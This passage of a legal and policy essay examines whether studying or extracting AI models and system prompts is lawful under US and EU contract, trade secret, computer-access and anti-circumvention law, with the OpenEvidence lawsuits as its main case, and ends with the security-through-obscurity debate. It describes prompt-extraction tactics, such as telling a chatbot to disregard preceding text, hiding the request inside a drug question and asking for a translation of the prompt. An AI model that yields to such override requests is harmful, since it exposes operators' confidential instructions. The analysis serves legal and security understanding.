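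SAS also sued World Programming in North Carolina over much the same conduct, and won. The federal courts there held that the company had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering, although studying the program had been lawful in Europe. A jury also found that the company had obtained the licence by fraud and awarded about $26.4 million, which the judge tripled to about $79 million under a state law on unfair trade practices. In 2018 the English High Court refused to enforce the award, partly because doing so would conflict with the policy of the Software Directive.

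It is less clear whether the directive protects someone who studies a hosted model. Article 5(3) refers to a person with the right to use "a copy", and a subscriber to ChatGPT or Claude never receives one. Article 5(3) applies more clearly to software that runs on the customer's machine, such as Claude Code.

It is also unsettled whether weights are a "computer program". The directive says that the term includes preparatory design material but doesn't otherwise define it. One reason to include weights is that they determine what the computer produces, but they are also a file of numbers that separate software has to read, and no programmer wrote them. In a case between Sony and the game accessory company Datel, the Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that the directive doesn't protect variable data that a game stores in memory while it runs, if nobody could use the data to reproduce the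 program. Weights don't change while a model answers, so the ruling doesn't settle the question.

If weights are not a program, the provider can't claim software copyright in them, but users can't rely on Article 8 to study them either. The Court of Justice considered a similar gap in a 2015 case, in which Ryanair sought to stop a price-comparison website from using its flight data. The EU's database rules also void some contract terms, but the court held that this limit doesn't cover databases the rules don't protect. The rules therefore left Ryanair free to restrict use of its data by contract, subject to national law. American courts that favour preemption, by contrast, treat the absence of copyright as a reason not to let a contract replace it.

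### One leaked prompt in both systems

Suppose a company sells a tax assistant by subscription. It has written a 2,000-word system prompt on which questions to ask about a client's income and how to handle doubtful answers. A subscriber accepts terms that forbid discovering the assistant's components, then gets the prompt by asking the assistant for it and posts it online. A rival that has never used the assistant finds the post and builds the same procedure into its own product.

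In the United States, the company can easily show that the subscriber agreed to the terms. It can reasonably argue that the prompt is a component, but it would struggle to prove what her post cost it. A court in Chicago would follow ProCD and probably reject a preemption defence. In New York, the subscriber could cite ML Genius and argue that a claim about posting text belongs to copyright law.

The company wrote the prompt, so it may be able to sue her for copyright infringement instead, once it has registered the work. It could also ask the website to take the post down. She might claim fair use, particularly if she published the prompt to show that the assistant was giving clients biased advice.

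In the EU, the subscriber could rely on Article 5(3) only if a court accepted that the prompt is part of a computer program and that using a remote service counts as using a copy. Even then, the article would protect only her effort to understand how the assistant works. It would not allow her to publish the full prompt, which may have its own copyright as a literary work. As a consumer, she could also argue that the ban is unfair under EU rules on standard contracts.

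The rival's position is much the same in both places. It never agreed to the terms and didn't persuade the subscriber to break them, so the company has no contract claim against it. Copying the prompt word for word might infringe copyright, but rewriting the procedure in its own words probably wouldn't. Unless trade secret law helps, the company can recover only from the subscriber. The rival can keep using the procedure even if the company replaces the prompt the same day.

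## Trade secret, computer-access and anti-circumvention claims

The rival in the last example, which copied a tax assistant's procedure from a leaked prompt, could be liable under trade secret law, which doesn't require a contract. In the United States, a company that uses a secret may be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone else obtained the secret by improper means. Two other federal laws apply to people who never accepted any terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2025 OpenEvidence brought claims under all three laws against a competitor that had allegedly tried to extract the system prompt of OpenEvidence's medical chatbot.

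### What the trade secret statute protects

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) covers almost any business or technical information if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The weights of a commercial model easily meet both conditions while they stay on the provider's servers. A system prompt may also meet them, but that is harder to show because the model might reveal it to a user.

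The owner then has to prove misappropriation, which means someone acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it when they should have known it was obtained that way. Under the DTSA, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. A drinks company that buys a competitor's soda and works out the recipe in a laboratory has therefore not misappropriated it, and may publish what it learned.

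However, according to the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws and much of the DTSA, the person must also have acquired the product fairly, for example by buying it on the open market. A researcher who calculates a hidden dimension from log-probabilities that OpenAI offers to all its API customers seems to meet that condition, though one who opened the account under a false name may not.

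These rules suit some secrets better than others. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* reported that the trade secret claim in OpenEvidence's case interested lawyers and law professors most, and that it might run into difficulty because reverse engineering is lawful.

### When a contract forbids looking

The DTSA does not address whether a contract can remove the exception for reverse engineering. A provider would argue that a user who promised not to reverse engineer the model, and then did, used improper means. The user would answer that the statute lists breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", which is different from a promise not to reverse engineer. An employee who is told a recipe agrees not to disclose it, but a customer who accepts a reverse-engineering ban has not been told the secret and agrees only not to find it out.

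American courts have disagreed, mostly under similar state laws, about whether reverse engineering in breach of a contract can support a trade secret claim. In 1958 the Texas Supreme Court ruled for K&G, which rented out a magnetic tool for recovering metal objects from oil wells. A customer had agreed not to take the tool apart, but did so and built its own version. In 2012 a federal court in Los Angeles dismissed a trade secret claim by Aqua Connect against a competitor, Code Rebel. Code Rebel had allegedly downloaded a trial version of Aqua Connect's software, accepted a licence that banned reverse engineering, and reverse engineered the program anyway. The court held that this could be a breach of contract but wasn't an improper means of acquiring a trade secret under California's statute.

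Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court had gone further in a 2003 case about software that unlocked DVDs. In a separate opinion, he wrote that no authority allowed a company to use a consumer form contract to redefine improper means and then sue people who had never agreed to the contract. His opinion isn't binding, but it fits chatbots closely because their terms are also form contracts. K&G dealt with a business that had rented a tool, and a court could follow both opinions by treating negotiated promises differently from standard terms.

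A provider has a better precedent for attacks that need many queries. Compulife sold life insurance quotes and let the public look them up one at a time on a website. A competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could see each quote, because no person could have gathered so many by hand. A provider could make the same argument about distillation, since disclosing any one answer is harmless but the collection is valuable. But Compulife's quotes came from a database it had compiled and kept secret, whereas a model generates each answer afresh.

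Under Article 3 of the EU's trade secrets directive (2016/943), a person may lawfully acquire a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product if the product has been made available to the public, or if the person lawfully possesses it and has no legally valid duty to limit the acquisition of the secret. Under the directive's explanatory Recital 16, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though other laws may limit such agreements.

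The European rule gives contracts more power over trade secrets than the American statute expressly does, although the EU's software rules override some of the same contracts. How much more depends on how a court reads Article 3. Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 has separate clauses for products available to the public and products lawfully in someone's possession, and it lets a contractual duty restrict study only in the second case. On that reading, a ban in the terms of service wouldn't make it unlawful to study a chatbot that anyone can use, though it might for a product supplied only to selected businesses. The directive doesn't settle whether a subscriber to a remote service "possesses" anything. It also forbids acquiring secrets by unauthorised access or by conduct contrary to honest commercial practices, which would probably cover using a false identity.

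### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed in federal court in Massachusetts on 26 February, accuses Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and its co-founder Louis Mullie of trying to extract the system prompt of OpenEvidence's chatbot.

OpenEvidence let the public ask two questions a week of a model trained on a smaller dataset. Healthcare professionals could use its best model without limit if they registered with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that the US government assigns to clinicians. OpenEvidence alleged that on 27 September 2024 Mullie, a Canadian physician without an NPI, registered with one belonging to a medical professional in Florida. On about 9 November he allegedly sent dozens of prompts asking for the chatbot's instructions. Some asked directly, while others hid the request in a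 question about a drug or told the model to disregard the preceding text. One contained a taunt, which OpenEvidence presented as proof of malice.

OpenEvidence sent Pathway a letter on 19 December demanding that it stop, and alleged that Pathway tried to use the platform again afterwards. OpenEvidence made five claims in court and asked for damages, the destruction of any product derived from its secrets, and access to Pathway's source code and internal messages. In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case.

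| Claim | OpenEvidence's allegation | Pathway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway obtained or threatened to obtain the system prompt by deception | OpenEvidence identified no particular secret and described only attempts |
| Computer access | Mullie got in with someone else's number, and the response cost over $5,000 | The site was public, and nobody took or damaged anything |
| Breach of contract | Mullie impersonated a clinician and tried to circumvent protective measures | Visitors didn't have to accept the terms, and there was no loss |
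| Circumvention | Mullie bypassed the registration check and the chatbot's built-in refusals | He used an ordinary account, and typing a question isn't circumvention |
| Unfair competition under Massachusetts law | Pathway used what it took to compete for customers in the state | Nothing Pathway did took place mainly in Massachusetts |

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described the main event as a single 15-minute chat. Pathway said that Mullie had registered under his own name and email address, and that the chatbot had answered with variations of a message that the question was outside its scope. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a physician to open a Pathway account, and said such testing was common in the industry.

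Perko's *Defending the Algorithm™* summarises Pathway's defence as a claim that questioning a chatbot through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Pathway's brief doesn't use the term "reverse engineering". Pathway argued more cautiously that the chat had produced nothing, so there was no acquisition for a court to classify as proper or improper. The clauses that OpenEvidence quoted from its terms didn't mention reverse engineering either. They dealt with impersonation, automated access and circumvention of protective measures, so even a judgment might not have tested the kind of ban that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

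To distinguish fair testing from theft, OpenEvidence said that comparing a competitor's answers with one's own is like tasting its soda, whereas prompt extraction is like sneaking into the factory or impersonating a trusted colleague to get the recipe. The second comparison fits the borrowed NPI well but is less convincing for the questions put to the chatbot. A user who asks a chatbot for its instructions uses only the access he was given, and may not be impersonating anyone. He is more like a customer who asks a shop assistant for the recipe and sometimes gets it. If he lies to the model, for example by claiming to be one of its developers, a court would have to decide whether a person can make a "misrepresentation" to a machine.

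OpenEvidence's trade secret claim was weakest on whether Pathway's attempts to extract the prompt had succeeded. OpenEvidence said only that it believed Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt, and pointed to how fast Pathway had grown. A similar inference failed in xAI's suit against OpenAI, which xAI filed after eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI. Two of them had allegedly taken source code and other confidential files. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, as Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains. She dismissed it again in June without permission to amend, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

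Pathway slightly overstated the point, though, when it argued that the DTSA doesn't cover attempts. Courts can issue injunctions against "threatened" misappropriation, and OpenEvidence had pleaded threatened as well as actual misappropriation. A provider that catches an attack in progress might therefore get an order to stop it, even if it couldn't recover damages.

OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint on 21 August 2025, alleging an elaborate conspiracy to steal its technology through unauthorised access and systematic data extraction. By then Doximity, a larger American company that runs a network for doctors, had announced it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct. On 23 October it withdrew the Pathway case but kept the right to raise the allegations again, saying it would be more efficient to pursue them in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg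 Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The court never ruled on Pathway's arguments.

### How secret a prompt can be

A company that sues over prompt extraction must show that it took reasonable measures to protect the prompt and that the defendant acquired it anyway. These requirements are in tension. If the chatbot refused every request, the measures look good but the defendant acquired nothing. If it revealed the prompt to someone who simply asked, the defendant can argue that the company left the secret in plain view and that the prompt was "readily ascertainable" by proper means. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers that compares OpenEvidence's theory to the film cliché of a spy injecting a captive with truth serum, identifies this as one of the main questions that the Pathway case left open.

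Trade secret law doesn't require perfect security. In 1970 the Fifth Circuit ruled against two photographers who had flown over a chemical plant DuPont was building in Texas and photographed equipment from which an expert could work out a secret process. The court found their methods improper even though they hadn't trespassed or broken any promise. It thought it unreasonable to expect DuPont to put a roof over a construction site, and didn't want to make companies guard against spying they couldn't have anticipated or prevented.

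A chatbot's owner can make part of that argument. No known defence stops prompt extraction completely, and it would be odd if that meant a whole type of product could have no secrets. But the owner can't claim to be surprised by extraction, since OpenEvidence itself told the court that people had been publicising prompt injection as a threat since 2022. Researchers have often extracted prompts with a single ordinary question. An owner who knows this can keep valuable procedures in software that runs outside the model, where a question can't retrieve them, whereas DuPont had no comparable way to hide its plant while building it.

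OpenEvidence said it let only a few employees see the prompt and had all staff and consultants sign confidentiality agreements. It also said it used encryption, trained its model to resist prompt injection and banned accounts that tried it. The controls on staff would matter if an employee had taken the prompt. They are less relevant to the chat window, where the company gave the model the prompt every time an outsider asked a question.

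OpenEvidence also had to say what its secret was. It called the prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" but didn't show it to the court, even under seal. Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes system prompts, so a prompt isn't automatically a trade secret. General instructions to be accurate and polite would have little value, but a company can answer Pathway's point by identifying the parts of its prompt that competitors wouldn't think of, such as the order in which a medical assistant weighs different kinds of study.

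Terms of service can serve as evidence on several of these points even if a court wouldn't enforce them as a contract. A ban on extraction shows that the company regarded the prompt as confidential and makes it harder for a user to claim he had no reason to know that. OpenEvidence went further and argued that its terms gave Pathway a duty of confidentiality. That is doubtful, at least on the clauses it quoted, which prohibit impersonating anyone or circumventing protections but don't require users to keep anything secret. Perko also warns that terms alone may not count as sufficient protection, and recommends technical controls and records of each incident.

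The terms can also hurt the owner of a secret, as *Trinidad v. OpenAI* shows. Trinidad, who represented herself, claimed that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed in conversations with its public AI tool. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the case on 5 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, he reasoned that she had voluntarily shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. He held that she had consented to this whether or not the terms were enforceable, and that owning her outputs under those terms didn't make them secret.

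The ruling is relevant to the bank from the first section, which sends its system prompt to a provider with every request. If its contract obliges the provider to keep customers' data confidential, the bank can show that it shared the prompt in confidence. An operator that tested its prompt in an employee's personal chatbot account might not be able to show this. The ruling didn't deal with business contracts of that kind, and it doesn't bind other courts.

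When the subscriber in the tax example posts the prompt, the company might have a claim against the rival if her method was improper and the rival had reason to know it. But a trade secret loses its protection once it spreads widely online. In the DVD case, a California appeals court lifted an injunction in 2004 partly because the code had already spread around the world. A rival that copied the procedure within an hour of the post would be in a weaker position than one that found it on dozens of websites a month later.

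### Computer access after Van Buren

The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. In most civil cases the victim has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The Act applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second of these offences in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. Department policy forbade the search, but he was allowed to use the database for his work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse information they are entitled to see. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits, or whether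 contracts and policies can too.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the same idea to websites. It held that hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, probably hadn't acted without authorisation, because a page open to everyone has no access restriction to bypass. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000.

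Pathway relied on *hiQ*, but OpenEvidence had a good counterargument. Its free service was public, but the unlimited version with the better model required registration, and Mullie had allegedly used another clinician's NPI to get that version. The answers he received there were information, even if they revealed nothing about the prompt. Pathway replied that he could have put the same questions to the public version without logging in. The registration check was also weak. Anyone can look up a clinician's NPI on a government website, so the number serves more to identify a clinician than to authenticate the user.

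The letter of 19 December may have helped OpenEvidence more than the NPI did. Pathway quoted *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, for the rule that breaching a website's terms isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA. But Facebook won its CFAA claim in that case because Power Ventures carried on after receiving a letter telling it to stop. If Pathway did the same, the precedent supports OpenEvidence. Neither Ninth Circuit ruling binds a court in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit. In 2003 the First Circuit suggested that a website could withdraw authorisation by explicitly stating what it forbids, though *Van Buren* makes that view harder to defend.

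A CFAA claim over prompt extraction looks much weaker if the user didn't give a false identity or receive a warning letter. Suppose an ordinary subscriber asks the tax assistant for its instructions. She is allowed to use the computer, so the company would have to show that the prompt was in a part of it she wasn't entitled to reach. The company could compare the model's training to refuse with a closed gate. She could answer that the model has no such parts, because it processes the prompt and her question as one sequence, and that the company's software sent her the text. Getting the prompt doesn't prove she was entitled to it, just as guessing a password correctly doesn't make a login lawful. But if a court treated the training as a gate, rephrasing a question could become a federal crime, and judges tend to interpret criminal statutes narrowly to avoid such results.

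The loss requirement is another obstacle. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 on investigating and blocking accounts. Loss under the Act includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, which supports OpenEvidence. Pathway argued that the cost of blocking a competitor who had damaged nothing didn't qualify, citing a passage in *Van Buren* that describes the Act as concerned with technological harms such as corrupted files.

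A more recent ruling concerns software that acts for a user. In March 2026, Amazon obtained an injunction against Perplexity, whose AI assistant logs in to users' own Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court concluded, on the facts before it, that the person using the tool "accesses" the website and the tool does not. If other courts extend this to programs that extract prompts automatically, a provider may find it easier to sue the people who run such a program than the company that made it.

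### Whether a refusal is a lock

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to support digital locks such as the encryption on DVDs. Section 1201 of the act forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A company that wins a Section 1201 claim can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its loss. This makes the claim attractive in extraction cases, where the loss is often hard to prove.

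A measure controls access under the statute if, in its ordinary operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Passwords and encryption with a key fit this definition. An instruction that tells a model not to reveal its prompt fits it badly, because an authorised user has no password to enter that would make the chatbot display the text. The same request may also fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

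The closest ruling is Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025), in a case that the digital publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI. Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring instructions on its websites that told bots not to collect the contents. Stein dismissed that claim because the publisher had failed to show that such instructions were a technological measure, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) explains. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, calls it the first such ruling in a copyright case about AI.

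A provider could distinguish the case because a model's refusal does withhold the text, at least for a while, whereas the instructions on Ziff Davis's websites didn't stop a bot that ignored them. Courts also haven't required access controls to be strong. In 2000 a New York court held that DVD encryption qualified for protection even though a teenager in Norway had helped to break it. A provider would have a better case with a separate filter that blocks any reply containing the system prompt than with an instruction inside the prompt, because the filter checks every reply, whatever the model was persuaded to write. Even then, a court might ask whether a user who asks for a translation of the prompt has bypassed the filter or only requested something it doesn't check.

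Pathway also cited a 2024 US Copyright Office report on exemptions from section 1201. According to Pathway, the Office concluded that adversarial prompts don't count as circumvention because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The Office's view doesn't bind courts, but it is the most direct official statement on the subject. Pathway added that a measure doesn't qualify under section 1201 if it blocks one form of access but leaves another open, quoting a 2004 decision about printer software that any buyer could read from the printer's memory.

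OpenEvidence also had trouble naming the protected work. Its claim covered source code, other software and the chatbot's answers. Nobody accused Mullie of accessing the source code, the answers may not be protected by copyright, and a system prompt is software only in a loose sense.

Courts have been more receptive to circumvention claims when the owner uses a real technical protection. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026) reports that Judge DeMarchi let a claim proceed over footage that a defendant had allegedly copied with software that defeats YouTube's protections. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that circumvention is a separate violation, whether or not the copying was fair use. If a court ever accepted a model's refusal as a technical protection, the same argument could be used against a journalist who extracted a prompt to criticise it.

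### OpenEvidence v. Doximity

OpenEvidence sued Doximity, its chief technology officer and its director of AI products on 20 June 2025, making allegations much like those against Pathway. It alleged that Doximity's staff had posed as physicians, used the physicians' NPIs to register and asked the chatbot to recite its rules. OpenEvidence claimed that Doximity then used what it obtained to speed up its own AI products, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade*. A third suit, against Veracity Health, was settled that autumn, Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports.

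Doximity denied the allegations and countersued in September for false advertising, defamation and breaches of Massachusetts consumer law. On 29 October OpenEvidence amended its complaint to add Pathway and several individuals as defendants, according to Doximity's investor disclosure, *Commitments and Contingencies*.

OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claim, so it no longer had to describe its system prompt and prove that Doximity had obtained it. It continued with claims under the CFAA and for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to 何 (2026), *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, a Taiwanese report based on the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. The report adds that Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to proceed in January. At that stage a judge normally considers only whether the alleged facts would support a claim if they were true, so the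 decision didn't establish that anyone had broken the law. But it suggests that a provider can get past this stage without claiming a trade secret, at least when it also alleges that the users lied about who they were.

The companies told the court on 15 October 2026 that they had settled in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). The next day they asked it to permanently dismiss all claims and counterclaims. At the time, the case was in discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its relevant documents. OpenEvidence had begun by demanding Pathway's source code and internal messages, but was now facing a deadline to hand over important messages of its own.

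## The general argument about secrecy in security

Trade secret law can protect a secret whether or not keeping it makes anyone safer. Designers of ciphers, and later software, have argued since the nineteenth century about whether secrecy improves security. Many programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that hiding how a system works doesn't protect it. Soldiers have traditionally believed the opposite, a view expressed in the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships".

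### Why a key is a better secret than a design

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, a survey of military ciphers. He listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it. The third concerns the key, the word or number that determines how the cipher scrambles a particular message. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

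Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who wrote *Communication theory of secrecy systems* (1949), expressed the same idea as "The enemy knows the system", according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a Tel Aviv University wiki page. Under both versions, designers must assume that the enemy will obtain the design and keep messages safe anyway, but they don't have to publish it.

A key is easier to protect than a design. It is short (a modern key can be just 128 bits), and only the people or machines that use it need a copy, whereas everyone who builds or repairs a cipher machine learns something about its design. A key is also much easier to replace than a design. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that people can use different keys at different times and places, so the loss of one does limited damage.

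The same post adds that the owner of a randomly chosen key can calculate how much work an attacker would need to guess it. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible 128-bit keys. An attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about 5 quintillion years on average to find the key. Nobody can do this calculation for a secret design, because there is no list of possible designs to count and an engineer might work out the design in an afternoon.

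Some secrets can't be reduced to a key. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, as CITP puts it, so it has to hide the ship's route across the ocean. On this view, cryptographers object only to depending on a secret that is hard to keep or replace when a better one is available.

### When openness helps both sides equally

In software, the argument has mostly been about whether to publish source code, the text that programmers write. Publishing it lets volunteers find and fix flaws, but also lets attackers look for flaws to exploit. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out.

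His argument relies on a model of how software becomes more reliable through testing. Each flaw i has some chance Eᵢ of causing a failure in one random test, so it remains undiscovered after t tests with probability exp(−Eᵢt). The expected number of failures in the next test is then

E = Σ Eᵢ exp(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1 and each test takes an hour, software that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once every 10,000 hours.

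Suppose the owner keeps the source code secret, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If λ is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing without the code find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with it. More flaws remain, and an attacker who had the code would find one in about 2,000 hours. But attackers don't have the code either, so secrecy slows them by the same factor as the testers, and they need about 10,000 hours.

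The owner does gain an advantage if its own staff test with the code and attackers have to search without it. Anderson thought this advantage would not last for a large commercial product. A few dozen employees might test the product with the code, but tens of thousands of outsiders would then test it without the code, and their combined effort would soon outweigh that of the employees, even if λ were 100.

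Anderson acknowledged that real systems aren't ideal. His result assumes that there are many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that owners fix them immediately. If nobody fixes the flaws, openness helps attackers more than defenders. Research he cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

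Attackers also have an advantage when a system has a very large number of rare flaws. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, so there is about a 0.1% chance that these include the one the attacker found. This advantage exists whether the code is public or secret, but it weakens the claim that publishing code makes it safe. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found that the available data were consistent with people discovering flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, fixing flaws barely reduces the number left, and publishing flaws may do more harm than good.

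Anderson also noted that a system can be closed by law instead of by engineering, for example by a ban on reporting defects. His argument for equal effects then no longer holds, because a legal ban slows only those who obey it. In the example above, honest testers would still find only a fifth as many flaws per hour, but a criminal who ignored the ban would search at full speed and find a flaw in 2,000 hours instead of 10,000.

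A ban can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction banning reports of flaws in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had described as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers published a report on their attacks in the days before the hearing on the injunction, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

### How much attackers learn from each attempt

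Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, tried to explain why programmers and soldiers disagree about secrecy. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but badly against the second if the first survived or if friends saw him fall and told others where it was. The owner can restore the surprise by filling it in and digging another elsewhere. A hidden camera stays useful longer because trespassers may never learn it is there.

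The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and whether they tell each other. Swire thought all three usually favour openness in computer security. An army that attacks a walled city risks its soldiers' lives, but a hacker can probe a firewall from home thousands of times. He imagined a program with 12 possible ways in, 11 of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with one copy would probably fail, but one with a dozen copies could try every way in and then post the right one on the internet.

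Dave Aitel (2004), replying on a security mailing list, objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, since he can run it as often as he likes. Swire answered that the attacker can't always do this when the program runs on someone else's computer.

Swire extended the model in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). As Cybersecurity Wiki summarises it, disclosure has two separate effects. Attackers may learn of a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and defenders may learn how to fix it, or more of them may learn that it exists. The combinations of these effects give four cases, each with its own policy.

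| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: it hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell defenders selectively |

An army gains little by publishing a new defensive plan, because it can send the plan to its own units and order them to follow it. The maker of a popular program can't order its customers to install a fix. It has to ask millions of people to install it, and attackers will hear about the fix too.

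The model can be hard to apply. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised it but argued that defenders will struggle to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. A defender who guesses too low will assume there are weeks left to respond when there aren't. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. It is hardest when attackers trade information privately, because the owner of a secret may be the last to learn that it is out.

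### Secrecy as one layer of defence

CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from a security research centre at Purdue University, says that people have misunderstood the slogan against obscurity, which its author helped popularise in 1990. A hidden design makes an attacker do more work and may force him to probe the system first, which gives the owner a chance to notice. Patel (2005), in *Security through obscurity*, likewise says that specialists' real objection is to relying solely on obscurity. A bank can reasonably keep the layout of its alarm system secret, provided the vault also has a strong door.

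But secrecy can make the owner overconfident. Anderson found that makers of security products often kept quiet about flaws and released fixes only when forced to by something such as television publicity. Managers who had told their bosses that a product was secure didn't want to admit otherwise. In one case, vendors told customers that attacks he and his colleagues had published were "not important", so the customers did nothing about them.

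Secrecy also means fewer people look for flaws on the owner's behalf. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, warned that hiding flaws makes repairs less likely, while attackers may find the flaws anyway and share them to gain status. Their example was a weakness in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers knew about the weakness long before most defenders did, and the silence probably delayed work on cryptographic protection. But Simson Garfinkel, in a comment on the CERIAS essay, pointed out that published code is safer only if people examine it and get the flaws fixed.

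Finally, a defence that relies mainly on secrecy can fail suddenly. Banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers for about 20 years. Some of the manuals were online, but few people outside the payment industry read them. According to Anderson, this changed after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The processors had gone so long without a known attack because few people had looked for one.

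Owners may also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to safety. Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have a similar incentive because they face no market test. Anderson thought vendors often used "security" to mean protection from competitors. An owner's decision to hide something is therefore weak evidence that hiding it protects the public.

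### What a secret is worth before and after it gets out

Suppose an attack on a system costs 10 if the design is public and 100 if the attacker has to work out the design first. The units could be days of work or thousands of dollars. Once any attacker publishes the design, every later attack costs 10. If there are n attacks in total and m of them happen before publication, the average cost is

10 + 90 × m/n

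| Attacks before publication | 10 attacks in total | 100 attacks in total | 1,000 attacks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 55 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 10.9 |

Secrecy makes attacks ten times as expensive when there are only ten attackers and none publishes, but it raises the average cost by about 1% when there are a thousand attackers and publication comes early.

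More attackers also make publication more likely. If each successful attacker has a 10% chance of publishing, a group of ten has a 35% chance of keeping the secret, but a group of a hundred has only a 0.003% chance. On average, about ten attackers must do the hard work of finding the secret themselves before someone publishes it, however many more are waiting.

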